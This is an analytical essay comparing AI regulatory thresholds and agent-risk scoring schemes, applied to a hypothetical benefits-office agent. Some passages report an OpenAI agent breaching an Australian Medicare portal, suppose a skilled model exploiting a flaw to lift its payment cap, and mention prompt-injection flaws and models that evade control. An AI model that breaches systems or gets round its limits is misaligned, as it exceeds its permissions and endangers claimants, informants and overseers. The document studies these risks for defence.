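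Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because this is hard to measure, the Act uses the amount of computation spent on training as a proxy. AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, which gives the official text as of July 2026, presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point arithmetic operations (FLOP).

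The developer has to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed the threshold or will cross it. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, but the Commission doesn't accept planned safeguards as a reason. Safeguards don't lower an impact level either, because it describes the harm before they are applied.

The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex XIII* reproduces the criteria, which include the model's size, training data, test results and number of users. The Commission presumes a high impact on the European market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model. Another criterion covers the model's autonomy and "the tools it has access to". This is the closest the Act's model rules come to covering an agent's permissions, but it is one factor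 in judging a model that thousands of customers share. It could cover a web browser that the developer supplies with the model, but could hardly cover one office's decision to connect an agent to 400,000 claimants' records.

Developers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce those risks throughout the model's life, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. An office that only uses such a model has none of these duties. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

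Compute is a practical measure because developers have to reserve computing power months ahead, so they know roughly how much they will use before training starts. It also doesn't require agreement on what counts as a dangerous ability. But AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, calls compute only one of the "relevant approximations" of capability and says the threshold should change as hardware and methods improve. The threshold has not changed, and Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably cross it within months and that the Commission had not committed to an update despite requests from experts and governments. The threshold would then cover many ordinary models as well as the most advanced ones it was meant to identify.

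### Company size in California and New York

California's SB 53 sets its threshold ten times higher. The law, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and a frontier developer as anyone who trains such a model. A *large* frontier developer also had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

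The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same two thresholds. New York originally defined large developers by compute, but Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that an amendment replaced this with California's revenue test. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois also has a frontier-model law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

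| Law | Line | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ FLOP, or designation by the Commission | Assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model |
| SB 53, all frontier developers | More than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a transparency report for each new model, report critical incidents within 15 days |
| SB 53, large frontier developers | The same, plus revenue above $500 million | Also publish and follow a safety framework, and summarize assessments of catastrophic risk |
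| RAISE Act | The same two lines as SB 53 | Similar duties, but with 72 hours to report incidents; large developers must also file a disclosure statement with the state |

Most of SB 53's duties have applied since January 2026, according to National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026). New York has opened registration, and its attorney general has created a unit to enforce the RAISE Act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

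California's legislature used a revenue threshold to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, not to measure danger. That is a fair aim for a law about paperwork, but it means that a start-up has lighter duties than a large company would for the same model. An assessor who used this threshold would be measuring the supplier's revenue rather than the model's danger.

Both states' laws address harm on a scale that few office agents could reach. They define catastrophic risk as a material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve help with weapons of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. The benefits agent can queue at most $1 million a day, so it would need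 1,000 days to queue $1 billion. A leaked list of informants could get someone killed, but one death is far below the states' threshold. An agent can therefore be at the top of the federal security scale and still fall far short of the harm these laws address.

The state laws also exclude harm that a model causes "in combination with other software" if the model did not materially contribute to it. This protects a developer from blame for a customer's faulty payment system. With an agent, the model usually chooses the payment and the other software carries it out, so the model's contribution would often be material. But the exclusion shows that the drafters expected whoever connected the other systems to be responsible for them.

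### A model just below the line

For most language models, a simple rule gives a good estimate of training compute. Let P be the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D the number of tokens, the word fragments that it trains on. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. The total is therefore:

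C ≈ 6 × P × D

Take an invented model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

C ≈ 6 × 10¹¹ × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is 90% of the European line and 9% of the line in California and New York.

The European result is too close to settle with this rule alone. The Commission accepts estimates with an error margin of 30%, which here gives a range from 6.3 × 10²⁴ to 1.17 × 10²⁵ FLOP, on both sides of the 10²⁵ threshold. The rule also covers only the main training run, but the EU and both states count later fine-tuning too. Fine-tuning that used another 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 12% of the main run, would take this model over the threshold. Developers now put a great deal of effort into this later training, so an estimate from P and D alone is likely to be low.

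The estimate can also be far too high. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and P in the formula should count only those. If a model has a trillion parameters but uses 100 billion per token, entering the full trillion would give 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times too much. Many developers publish neither number, so the benefits office would often have to ask the supplier before it could do the calculation.

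### Capability tiers

Companies that build frontier models also set thresholds based on what a model can do. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to describe in their published frameworks how they define and assess such thresholds, but lets the companies choose them.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves AI. Each area has a "High" and a "Critical" tier. In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it removes bottlenecks that limit attackers today, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards in place before releasing it. A model reaches Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. At that tier, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development.

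Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "critical capability levels". The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework sets them for weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research, and also addresses models that might undermine human control. The company tests for early signs that a model is approaching a level. If the model reaches one, the company reviews a written case for the model's safety before releasing it externally, and protects its parameters more strictly against theft.

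Anthropic long grouped its safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels. The third level was for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In May 2025 Anthropic applied that level's safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model had this capability, though it hadn't established that it did. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy to rely more on regular published risk reports.

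These tiers are better than compute at identifying dangerous models because they come from tests of the dangerous ability itself. Their weakness is that each company sets its own thresholds and evaluates its own models. The state laws limit this a little by requiring a large developer to follow its published framework. The developer can still lower its standards, but if it makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

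Most of the tiers are irrelevant to the benefits office's agent. For example, whether the model could help someone make nerve gas has no bearing on its work with claimants' addresses. The cybersecurity tiers do matter, because an agent that can break into computers may reach systems that the office didn't connect it to.

### The federal benchmark and the licensing dispute

The US government added its own capability threshold in 2026. Reddy's *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* explains that Executive Order 14409 of 2 June requires the national security agencies to build a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities and to design a framework through which developers can voluntarily ask whether an unreleased model qualifies. Developers of qualifying models would then give the government access up to 30 days before release. An earlier draft had 90 days, according to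 *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* says that the administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it.

Whether this is really voluntary is disputed. The order is voluntary on paper, since it disclaims any licensing requirement, but on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. One was Claude Fable 5, the publicly accessible version of Claude Mythos 5. The Brennan Center (2026) described the measure as a "chaotic federal ban" on foreigners' use of Fable 5. OpenAI then limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) cites the two cases as proof that the order created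 an involuntary system of preapproval. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) also treats the result as licensing in practice.

The two cases only partly support this argument. They show that the government can stop a release, but not that the framework requires permission, because both happened before the administration had finished the framework and export controls are a separate legal power. Even so, a developer that watched a competitor lose its best product for nearly three weeks has a strong reason to volunteer, so the critics are probably right about the framework's effect. The word "licensing" is too generous in one respect, because a licensing system normally has published conditions and a way to challenge a refusal. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* instead describes company-by-company interventions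 without clear rules.

An office rating an agent can't use a benchmark to judge what the model can do unless it knows the benchmark's threshold and whether the model was tested against it.

The withdrawal matters for the availability rating, which the benefits office set to low because its staff could take over if the agent were offline for a day. Anthropic's models were unavailable for 19 days. If the agent had depended on one of them, staff would have had to answer claimants' letters for almost three weeks, and some claimants might have gone without money the office owed them in that time. The office should check whether "low" still holds for an outage of that length, or arrange a second model to switch to.

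### The same agent on two models

Suppose the office does arrange a second model and changes nothing else. Its usual model took 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train and comes from a company with billions in revenue. The replacement is the hypothetical model from the estimate above, whose developer did too little further training to bring it over the European threshold.

| | Larger model | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|
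| Training compute | 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP | About 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Presumed systemic risk in the EU | Yes | No |
| Frontier model in California and New York | Yes | No |
| Sources and actions | Four and three | Four and three |
| Most it can queue in a day | $1 million | $1 million |
| Can it identify informants? | Yes | Yes |
| Security category | H-M-L | H-M-L |
| High-impact uses | Income changes and payments | Income changes and payments |

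The switch takes the model out of every legal tier but leaves the agent's permissions unchanged. An office that used those tiers as its impact level would have downgraded an agent that can still email informants' names to a suspect. Joining the fraud notes to the database only requires matching case numbers, which a model far below any of these thresholds can do.

The smaller model might even be the riskier choice for everyday work. If it misreads letters more often, it will more often mistake a one-off payment for monthly income. That would raise the likelihood of harm but not the impact level.

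SB 53 requires the developer of a model above the thresholds to publish the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on its use. A large developer also has to summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outside evaluators took part. The assessor should read these documents before approving the agent. A model below every threshold may never have been examined closely, and its developer may have published no such documents. In that case, the office has to ask for test results or run its own tests.

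### What training compute doesn't count

Training compute does not change when the office connects a payment tool, and it does not reflect the software around the model. A plain chatbot answers once and stops, but a program can run the same model in a loop, keep notes for it, check its work and divide a job among several copies. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes an example at the oil company ExxonMobil, where most of the authors work. The system uses several specialized agents under a supervisor to find and repair gaps in drilling data. Each agent alone rates at the third of five capability levels, because it can carry out a task that somebody has defined. Together they rate at the fourth without needing a new model, because the supervisor can turn "find and fix data gaps" into a search, a diagnosis and a repair.

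The thresholds also leave out the computation spent on an answer. The EU's recital counts computation that improves a model "prior to deployment", so work the model does later for a customer isn't included. Producing one token takes about two operations per parameter. The 100-billion-parameter model therefore uses about 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP for a reply of 1,000 tokens and 2 × 10¹⁶ for one in which it first reasons for 100,000 tokens. With a hundred times the computation, it can often solve problems that it would get wrong in a quick reply, but its legal classification stays the same.

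A crude training-compute threshold that is hard to dispute may be better than a subtler measure for deciding which companies must publish a safety framework. But nobody designed these thresholds to measure an agent's impact, which is a reason not to use them for that too.

### How capability extends access

The model still matters because the impact ratings so far assume that the agent's limits hold, and that depends partly on how good the agent is at getting around them.

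A model's capability can affect the severity of harm as well as its likelihood. Suppose the computer that enforces the benefits agent's payment limits has an old security flaw and is reachable from the agent's account. A weak model reaches 200 payments, gets an error message and stops. A model skilled at hacking might treat the error as an obstacle to paying claimants what the office owes them, find the flaw and raise the limit. Both agents have the same granted access, but the second has greater effective access and could queue more than the $1 million ceiling.

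AI agents have reached systems that no one meant them to reach. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026) reported that the Australian government did not learn of the breach until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". A rating based only on the systems the agent's owner had connected would have left out the portal, just as the inventories behind Anthropic's test incidents left out the open internet.

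The breach makes it hard to dismiss similar break-ins as far-fetched when rating an agent's impact. A less capable model might also have gotten in, though, since some systems are poorly protected.

It also reveals a gap in the rules for frontier models. Under SB 53, a critical safety incident generally requires death or injury, catastrophic harm, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A breach with minor direct effects would probably not qualify, so California's 15-day reporting deadline would not have applied even if the breach had happened in California. European regulators have taken a broader interest. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported in November that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

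The benefits office can account for the model's capability without scoring it separately. If the developer places the model in a high tier for cybersecurity capability, the assessor shouldn't rely on a limit when rating the agent's effective access until someone has tried to break that limit with a similarly skilled model. If the payment limit fails this test, the rating should use whatever limit remains, such as the account balance. For a model in this tier, the assessor should also list nearby systems that the agent could reach over the network, even if no tool connects to them.

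A high tier can add possible harms to the list, but a low tier shouldn't remove any, because the agent needs no special skill to misuse access the office has already given it.

This could make every agent on an advanced model look dangerous, since a skilled enough hacker might reach almost anything. The assessor can keep the list of reachable systems reasonable by including only those the agent's account can contact. The office can shorten the list by putting the agent on a separate network, which is also more practical than waiting for a useful model with weak hacking skills.

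### Rating capability and permission separately

In July 2026, Zheng and colleagues proposed giving each agent two ratings. A capability level from C1 to C5 describes what the system can do, and an allowed autonomy level from A1 to A5 describes how far the organization lets it act on its own. They compare this to how organizations treat employees, who may be fully able to do a job and still need approval before doing it.

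| Level | What the system can do (C) | What the organization allows (A) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recognize patterns and return a result when called | Run a single task when a person calls it |
| 2 | Reason well enough to advise people | Give advice, while people take every action |
| 3 | Plan and use tools to finish a defined task | Act under supervision, with approval, a way to undo the action, or another mitigation |
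| 4 | Work out and complete an open-ended job from a goal | Pursue a goal within fixed limits, without approval for each step |
| 5 | Run a whole operation and adapt over time | Make decisions alone under policies set in advance |

The assessor first rates the capability of the whole system, because this limits how much autonomy it can have. A C3 system can have at most A3 autonomy. The organization then decides whether the risk at that autonomy level is acceptable, considering the possible harm, whether people can reverse the system's actions, and who is accountable. If the risk isn't acceptable, the organization considers a lower level. A system that is too risky even at A1 needs a redesign.

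ExxonMobil's data-repair system rates C4, but the company runs it at A3, with a person approving consequential repairs, because the wrong repair job could corrupt other data. A second system, rated C3 and run at A2, only advises engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. An engineer who installs the wrong equipment in a well can't easily undo the mistake, and interpreting the reports takes experience that the system lacks.

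Under this scheme, the benefits agent plausibly rates C4 on the larger model, because it can read a letter, work out what the claimant needs and combine several tools to provide it. Staff approve its payments, but nobody approves its emails, and nobody can take back an email once a stranger has read it. Unless the office has some other protection, the agent is therefore working at A4, even though its manager might describe it as supervised. That is hard to justify while the fraud notes are connected, so the office would have to approve the emails, add another effective protection or disconnect the notes.

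If the smaller model made the system only C3, the limit would be A3 from the start. So this scheme gives the weaker model less freedom, while the frontier laws put fewer duties on it. These are compatible because they address different failures. A weak model may bungle a complicated job, while a strong one may get past a limit. An office that changes models should therefore check the agent again, whether the new model is weaker or stronger.

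There is little evidence for the proposal. Zheng and colleagues describe two systems at their own company and report no measurements of whether the levels prevented harm or whether different reviewers assigned the same ones. They leave calibration and consistency between teams to future work. Their question about acceptable risk also relies on ExxonMobil's existing risk questionnaires, so an organization without a good way to judge risk would have the two scales but still be unable to do the hardest step, deciding whether a risk is acceptable.

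The autonomy scale also leaves out reach. An agent that answers questions about travel rules and one that answers questions about informants could both be at A2, because people take every action for both. Separating capability from permission is still clearly better than a single "frontier" label, as long as "permission" includes the data and tools as well as the approvals. The benefits agent's file would then record C4, A4, the four sources and the three actions separately, and the office could update any one of them without changing the others.

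## Rating actions by tool, reversibility and autonomy

A single autonomy level, A4, covers all the benefits agent's actions, although staff approve its payments and nobody approves its emails. Other recent schemes focus more on the actions themselves, based on which tools the agent has, how fully and quickly someone can undo what it does with them (reversibility), and how much autonomy it has. Singapore's framework lists such factors and leaves the judgment to the organization, while three other schemes calculate a level.

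### Singapore's factors for severity and likelihood

IMDA first published its framework in January 2026 and revised it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. It treats risk as a function of how bad a failure would be and how probable it is. Five factors affect severity:

- how much error the agent's field of work can tolerate
- whether the agent can reach sensitive data
- whether it can reach external systems
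- whether it can change things or only read them, and how many kinds of action it can take
- how easily someone can reverse its changes

Another five affect likelihood:

- how freely the agent chooses its own steps
- how complex its task is
- how exposed it is to external systems
- whether an outside party supplies or runs it, which can limit what the organization sees and controls
- how complex the whole system is, for example because several agents hand work to each other

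External systems are on both lists because data moves in both directions. A failure is worse if the agent can send data out, since it can leak that data, and more likely if the agent reads the web, where it encounters more hostile text.

The framework has no weights, scores or cut-offs, so two assessors could agree on every factor and still disagree about whether the agent should be deployed. Its main strength is that it separates severity from likelihood, which the scoring schemes mostly don't do.

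In one of IMDA's case studies, Dayos, a company that sells automation software, sorted requests to its own IT help desk by how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. About 60% of requests, such as password resets, went into the lowest tier, where the agent works without an engineer and a reviewer audits a sample biweekly. For another 30%, such as failed connections between programs, the agent finds the cause and an engineer approves the fix. The agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

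Dayos rated kinds of task instead of the agent as a whole, so the same agent can work freely on harmless jobs and not at all on dangerous ones. Its lowest tier includes password resets, which Dayos counts as fully reversible. That label is misleading if an impostor requests the reset, because the help desk can reset the password again but nobody can undo what the impostor read in the meantime. The agent waits for the user's confirmation before closing the request, but that wouldn't help, because the impostor would be the one confirming.

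### An email, an edit and a payment

The benefits agent's three actions differ a great deal in how easily someone can undo them.

| Action | Can someone undo it? | Who approves it? | Serious foreseeable harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send an email | No, once the recipient has read it | Nobody | A suspect learns an informant's name and address |
| Edit a record | Usually, but not always its consequences | Nobody | A claimant loses her benefit because of a false income entry |
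| Queue a payment | Easily before staff release it; afterwards only if the bank or the recipient returns the money | Staff | Up to $1 million a day goes to impostors |

Email is the most dangerous of these actions, because nobody sees a message before the agent sends it or can retrieve it afterwards. A payment is the easiest to stop, though a manager would probably worry about payments first because they involve money.

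The harm from a wrong edit depends largely on how soon somebody notices it. If a caseworker corrects a false income figure within the hour, the claimant may never know. If she has already missed a month's benefit and couldn't pay her rent, correcting the figure won't undo the missed rent payment. An assessor should therefore record how long a mistake would probably go unnoticed, as well as whether the software has an undo function.

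### TrustX ARC and its twelve dimensions

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) turns factors like these into a questionnaire. The assessor scores the agent from 1 (low) to 3 (high) on twelve dimensions. The last column below gives plausible scores for the benefits agent, before accounting for staff approval of payments.

| Dimension | Scores 1 | Scores 3 | Benefits agent |
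|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person approves every action | No real-time oversight | 3, because nobody reviews emails or edits |
| Decision scope | One task | The whole enterprise | 1, because it decides one case at a time |
| Temporal coupling | Isolated actions | Continuous feedback loops | 2, because an edit can set off the payment software |
| Action authority | Reads or advises | Executes transactions | 3, because it makes payments |
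| System reach | One internal system | Other domains or third parties | 2, because it uses several internal systems |
| Blast radius | One user | The enterprise or the public | 3, because it serves 400,000 claimants |
| Persistence | No memory | Long-term memory | 2, because it remembers within a case |
| Reversibility | Fully reversible | Irreversible or cascading | 3, because of its emails |
| Control authority | Works alone | Directs fleets of agents | 1, because it can't start other agents |
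| Data sensitivity | Public data | Regulated or critical data | 3, because of the claimant records and fraud notes |
| Aggregation risk | None | Across sessions or by inference | 3, because it can identify informants |
| Data egress paths | Constrained outputs | Several tools or external paths | 3, because it can email anyone |

The 12 scores total 29 and average about 2.42. ARC places an agent in the low tier if every dimension scores 1 and the average is below 1.5, in the medium tier if the highest score is 2 or the average is at least 1.5, and in the high tier if any dimension scores 3. A separate five-level autonomy rating can also raise the tier. The benefits agent has seven scores of 3, so it is in the high tier, which brings controls such as outside validation and continuous monitoring.

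Liu and colleagues call the rule about a single 3 the "critical dimension" approach. It does prevent a low average from hiding one severe property, but it also leaves the average with nothing to do. If every dimension scores 1, the average is 1. An average of 1.5 requires at least one score of 2 or more, and that score already makes the agent medium. Apart from the separate autonomy rating, the whole calculation reduces to:

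tier = max(d₁, d₂, …, d₁₂)

where d₁ to d₁₂ are the twelve scores. This is the high-water mark applied to an agent's properties instead of its data, and it has the same weakness. Of the 3¹² = 531,441 possible sets of scores, one is low, 4,095 are medium and the other 527,345, more than 99%, are high. Real agents are not spread evenly over these sets. Even so, when Liu and colleagues scored typical examples of seven kinds of agent, none came out low and four came out high. One of the four was a decision-support tool that only advises people, which scored 3 for the regulated data it reads.

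The benefits office's tier wouldn't change until the office lowered all seven of its scores of 3. If staff approved only the agent's edits, the autonomy score would stay the same because the emails would still go out unreviewed. If staff approved everything the agent did, the autonomy score would fall, but the other six would remain at 3.

Liu and colleagues respond to the criticism that ARC is too restrictive by arguing that no number of low-risk properties should offset a high-risk one, and that finding high-risk properties early lets developers build safeguards around them. This is a good reason to count a single 3, but it doesn't help an office with thirty agents in the top tier decide which to examine when it only has time for five.

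The example scores also cast doubt on whether two assessors would agree. Transaction agents, which carry out purchases and payments, receive a 1 for action authority, although the rubric reserves that score for "read-only or advisory" agents and gives a 3 for authority to execute transactions. They are rated medium, but should be rated high under the rubric's own wording. Other assessors may well depart from the definitions in the same way. Liu and colleagues acknowledge subjective scoring as a primary limitation and say they tried to reduce the subjectivity with detailed definitions, but they report no test of agreement. They present the scores as illustrations, not assessments of real systems.

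### A formula for impact, autonomy and tools

Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, designed a score for banks, which already keep inventories of their financial models. It has three inputs:

- **I**, the impact, runs from 1 to 10. An agent that only looks up information gets 1, one whose recommendations go to a human decision-maker gets 5, and one that can write to a trading or credit-decision system without human confirmation gets 10.
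- **A**, the autonomy, runs from 1 to 5. At 1, a person approves every action. At 2, people can intervene before a timeout. At 3, they review logs daily. At 4, only exceptions reach a person, and at 5 nobody reviews individual actions.
- **T** is the sum of the agent's tools. A tool adds 0.5 if it reads internal data, 1 if it reads external data, 2.5 if it makes reversible changes and 5 if it makes irreversible ones. The sum stops at 20.

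The score is:

R = 0.6 × (I × A) + 0.4 × T

The maximum score is 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 20 = 38. Agents that score at least 28.5 points (75% of the maximum) are in the top tier, those that score at least 15.2 but less than 28.5 are in the middle tier (starting at 40%), and the rest are in the bottom tier.

The benefits agent's four sources add 4 × 0.5 = 2 to T. Sending email adds 5, editing records 2.5 and making payments 5, so T = 14.5. Suppose that the assessor sets I at 9, because the agent could expose informants, and A at 4, because payments go to staff while routine emails and edits don't. Then:

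R = 0.6 × (9 × 4) + 0.4 × 14.5 = 21.6 + 5.8 = 27.4

That is in the middle tier, 1.1 points short of the top tier. The table below also scores each action as if it were the only one the agent could take, with all four sources still connected.

| What the agent can do | I | A | T | R | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only send email | 9 | 5 | 7 | 29.8 | Top |
| Only edit records | 7 | 5 | 4.5 | 22.8 | Middle |
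| Only queue payments | 8 | 1 | 7 | 7.6 | Bottom |
| All of these | 9 | 4 | 14.5 | 27.4 | Middle |

The agent that can do everything rates lower than the one that can only send email. The extra tools add 3 points, but staff approval of payments lowers the autonomy score from 5 to 4, which subtracts 5.4 points. So the formula can hide a severe action even without averaging. An office that uses it should score each action separately and keep the highest score.

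The result also depends on the assessor's judgment. If a second assessor set I at 10 instead of 9, the agent would score 29.8 overall and move to the top tier. Setting A at 5 would have the same effect. Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj require the business owner to assign the impact score and the chief risk officer or a delegate to countersign it. That may catch an owner who understates the score, but it doesn't make 9 easier to distinguish from 10. Their definition of impact covers only financial and operational harm, which suits a bank better than an office that holds informants' addresses. The scores above also include harm to people.

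### One change at a time

Suppose the benefits office considers three improvements. Staff could approve every edit, the payments team could lower the daily cap from 200 payments to 40, or the payment system could hold each approved payment for two days so that staff could still cancel it.

| Change | Input that changes | R before | R after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval for edits | A for edits, from 5 to 1 | 22.8 | 6.0 |
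| Lower payment cap | I for payments, from 8 to 6 | 7.6 | 6.4 |
| Two-day hold on payments | Payment tool, from irreversible to reversible | 7.6 | 6.6 |

Approval has by far the largest effect on the score, although a false income entry harms the claimant just as much if a caseworker has approved it. The lower cap cuts the agent's daily ceiling by 80% but the score by only 1.2 points. Because the formula multiplies impact by autonomy, the same cap would cut the score by 6 points if nobody approved payments. Multiplying by autonomy makes some sense in an estimate of overall risk, but it would distort an impact level.

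Reversibility has little effect on the score. Making a tool's changes reversible lowers it by at most 0.4 × 2.5 = 1 point on a scale of 38, whatever the tool does. Delays are also hard to classify. If the office held every outgoing email for an hour, an assessor who treated the hold as reversibility would lower the email score from 29.8 to 28.8, still in the top tier. An assessor who treated it as a chance to intervene before a timeout would lower A from 5 to 2 and get 13.6, in the bottom tier. The hold can prevent harm only if someone reads the emails during that hour.

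Requiring approval for every action has a more worrying effect. With A at 1, the highest possible score is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 20 = 14, which is below the middle tier. An agent that could ruin a bank would therefore be in the bottom tier if a person had to approve each action. Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj require top-tier agents to pass tests with hostile prompts, but bottom-tier agents only need checks on the distribution of their outputs. The approver could then be the main protection against attacks that nobody had tested for.

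### The Agentic Impact Level

OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, is developing AIVSS, a system for ranking security flaws in AI agents. Its numerical version starts from the flaw's standard severity score, B, and raises it according to what the agent can do:

score = (B + (10 − B) × F/10 × H) × M

F is the sum of ten features of the agent, including its autonomy, tools and memory, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1. H ranges from 0.5 for a theoretical flaw to 1 for one that attackers are already exploiting. M ranges from 1 for weak safeguards to 0.67 for strong ones. OWASP notes that a flaw with a standard score of 2.1 might reach 7.1 in a powerful agent. In such cases it advises restricting the agent, because patching the flaw alone would leave most of the risk.

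A companion version of AIVSS replaces the arithmetic with lookup tables. One of its inputs is the Agentic Impact Level, which rates the agent instead of the flaw. CERT/CC's *AIVSS Agentic Impact Level*, from the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, defines three levels:

- A **copilot** assists people under their oversight and has no right to execute code.
- A **specialist** has significant autonomy within a defined domain.
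- A **prime mover** has broad autonomy and can direct other systems or change its own logic.

The agent's level depends on its execution power, environment and predictability. Each has three possible values, so the table has 27 rows. Four rows give copilot, sixteen give specialist and seven give prime mover. CERT/CC's *AIVSS Execution Power* has a separate 81-row table for determining execution power from four other inputs. The benefits agent would plausibly be rated as follows.

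| Input | Possible values | Benefits agent |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy of action | Gated, scoped, free-running | Free-running, because nobody approves emails or edits |
| Tool use | Viewer, operator, administrator | Administrator, because it changes live records |
| Self-modification | Fixed, tunable, mutable | Fixed |
| Planning | Reactive, assisted, autonomous | Autonomous |
| **Execution power** | Constrained, capable, high leverage | **High leverage** |
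| Environment and adaptation | Isolated, connected, pervasive | Connected, because incoming mail affects what it does |
| Predictability | Verifiable, uncertain, opaque | Uncertain, because logs only partly explain its choices |
| **Agentic Impact Level** | Copilot, specialist, prime mover | **Specialist** |

None of the office's three improvements would change this result. The tables don't take amounts of money or reversibility as inputs, and requiring approval for edits would leave the emails free-running. Even if staff approved every action, execution power would fall only to "capable", and the agent would still be a specialist. Removing all three of its actions might not help, because a free-running agent that can only read but plans autonomously also has high leverage.

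The table also ranks some agents above the benefits agent even though they can do much less. An agent with constrained execution power is a prime mover if its environment is pervasive and its behaviour opaque. One can defend this by arguing that nobody should trust an agent they can't predict, but CERT/CC gives no reasons for individual rows.

The Agentic Impact Level mostly describes how independently the agent works, so its name is misleading. To set a priority for fixing a flaw, CERT/CC's *AIVSS* combines this level with "systemic impact", which ranges from contained to critical, and with whether attackers know how to exploit the flaw. For a prompt injection flaw in the benefits agent, the method of attack is well known and the possible physical harm to informants makes the systemic impact critical, so the office should fix it outside its regular schedule. If the office borrowed only the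 Agentic Impact Level, it would leave out the harm. The tables are still a draft, and CERT/CC's overview has a placeholder where the description of AIVSS should be.

### Whether approval makes the harm smaller

IMDA lists autonomy among the factors for likelihood, which is right for a single action. Requiring approval lowers the chance that the agent sends a damaging email, but if the reviewer misses the problem, the email does as much damage as it would have without a review.

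Approval can reduce the loss from a long series of actions, but only if the reviewer is alert. Suppose an impostor gets the agent to queue 200 false payments of $5,000, and the reviewer approves three before noticing the pattern. The office loses $15,000 instead of $1 million. A cap of 40 payments would limit the loss even if the reviewer noticed nothing. An impact rating before safeguards should therefore be lowered for an enforced cap but not for an approval step.

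The numerical schemes blur this distinction. Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj's scheme can count human approval twice, because approval lowers the autonomy score and also keeps an agent from reaching the top of the impact scale. OWASP's formula can also count it twice, as reduced autonomy and as a safeguard. Strong safeguards multiply the whole score by 0.67, which caps it at 6.7, in OWASP's medium band. Even a flaw that could get an informant killed would therefore rate at most medium in an agent with strong safeguards. OWASP calls 0.67 provisional and plans to adjust it when organizations report how well their safeguards work.

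### Where the weights come from

None of these schemes derives its weights or cut-offs from records of actual harm. Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj set the 0.6 without deriving it, and they describe the cap of 20 on the tool score as a design choice for their simulation that a real organization would need to calibrate. They have good reason to limit the tool score. A formula that added the points for every tool to I × A, without the 0.6, the 0.4 or the cap, would give 32 points to an agent that only searches documents but has 60 read-only tools, and would rank it near the top.

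Even with the cap, that search agent gets the full 20 points for tools, while an agent that executes trades gets 13. The search agent is still in the bottom tier, with 9.2 points overall, because its impact and autonomy scores are low. Whether it belongs there depends on what someone could learn by combining its 60 sources, which the formula doesn't consider.

Their simulation used 17 invented agents. When the trading agent failed a test, the system correctly blocked the six agents that relied on it and left the other ten running. This is evidence that the alarm system works as designed, but not that an agent scoring 30 does more harm than one scoring 20, because the simulation included no harm. Liu and colleagues offer only illustrative examples.

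OWASP warns that its scores show order but not distance, so the step from 5 to 6 need not equal the step from 9 to 10. It therefore says that averaging them across flaws is meaningless. Multiplying I by A calls for the same caution, because nobody has shown that an agent at level 4 is twice as autonomous as one at level 2. The warning also applies to OWASP's own formula, which adds ten scores of the same kind.

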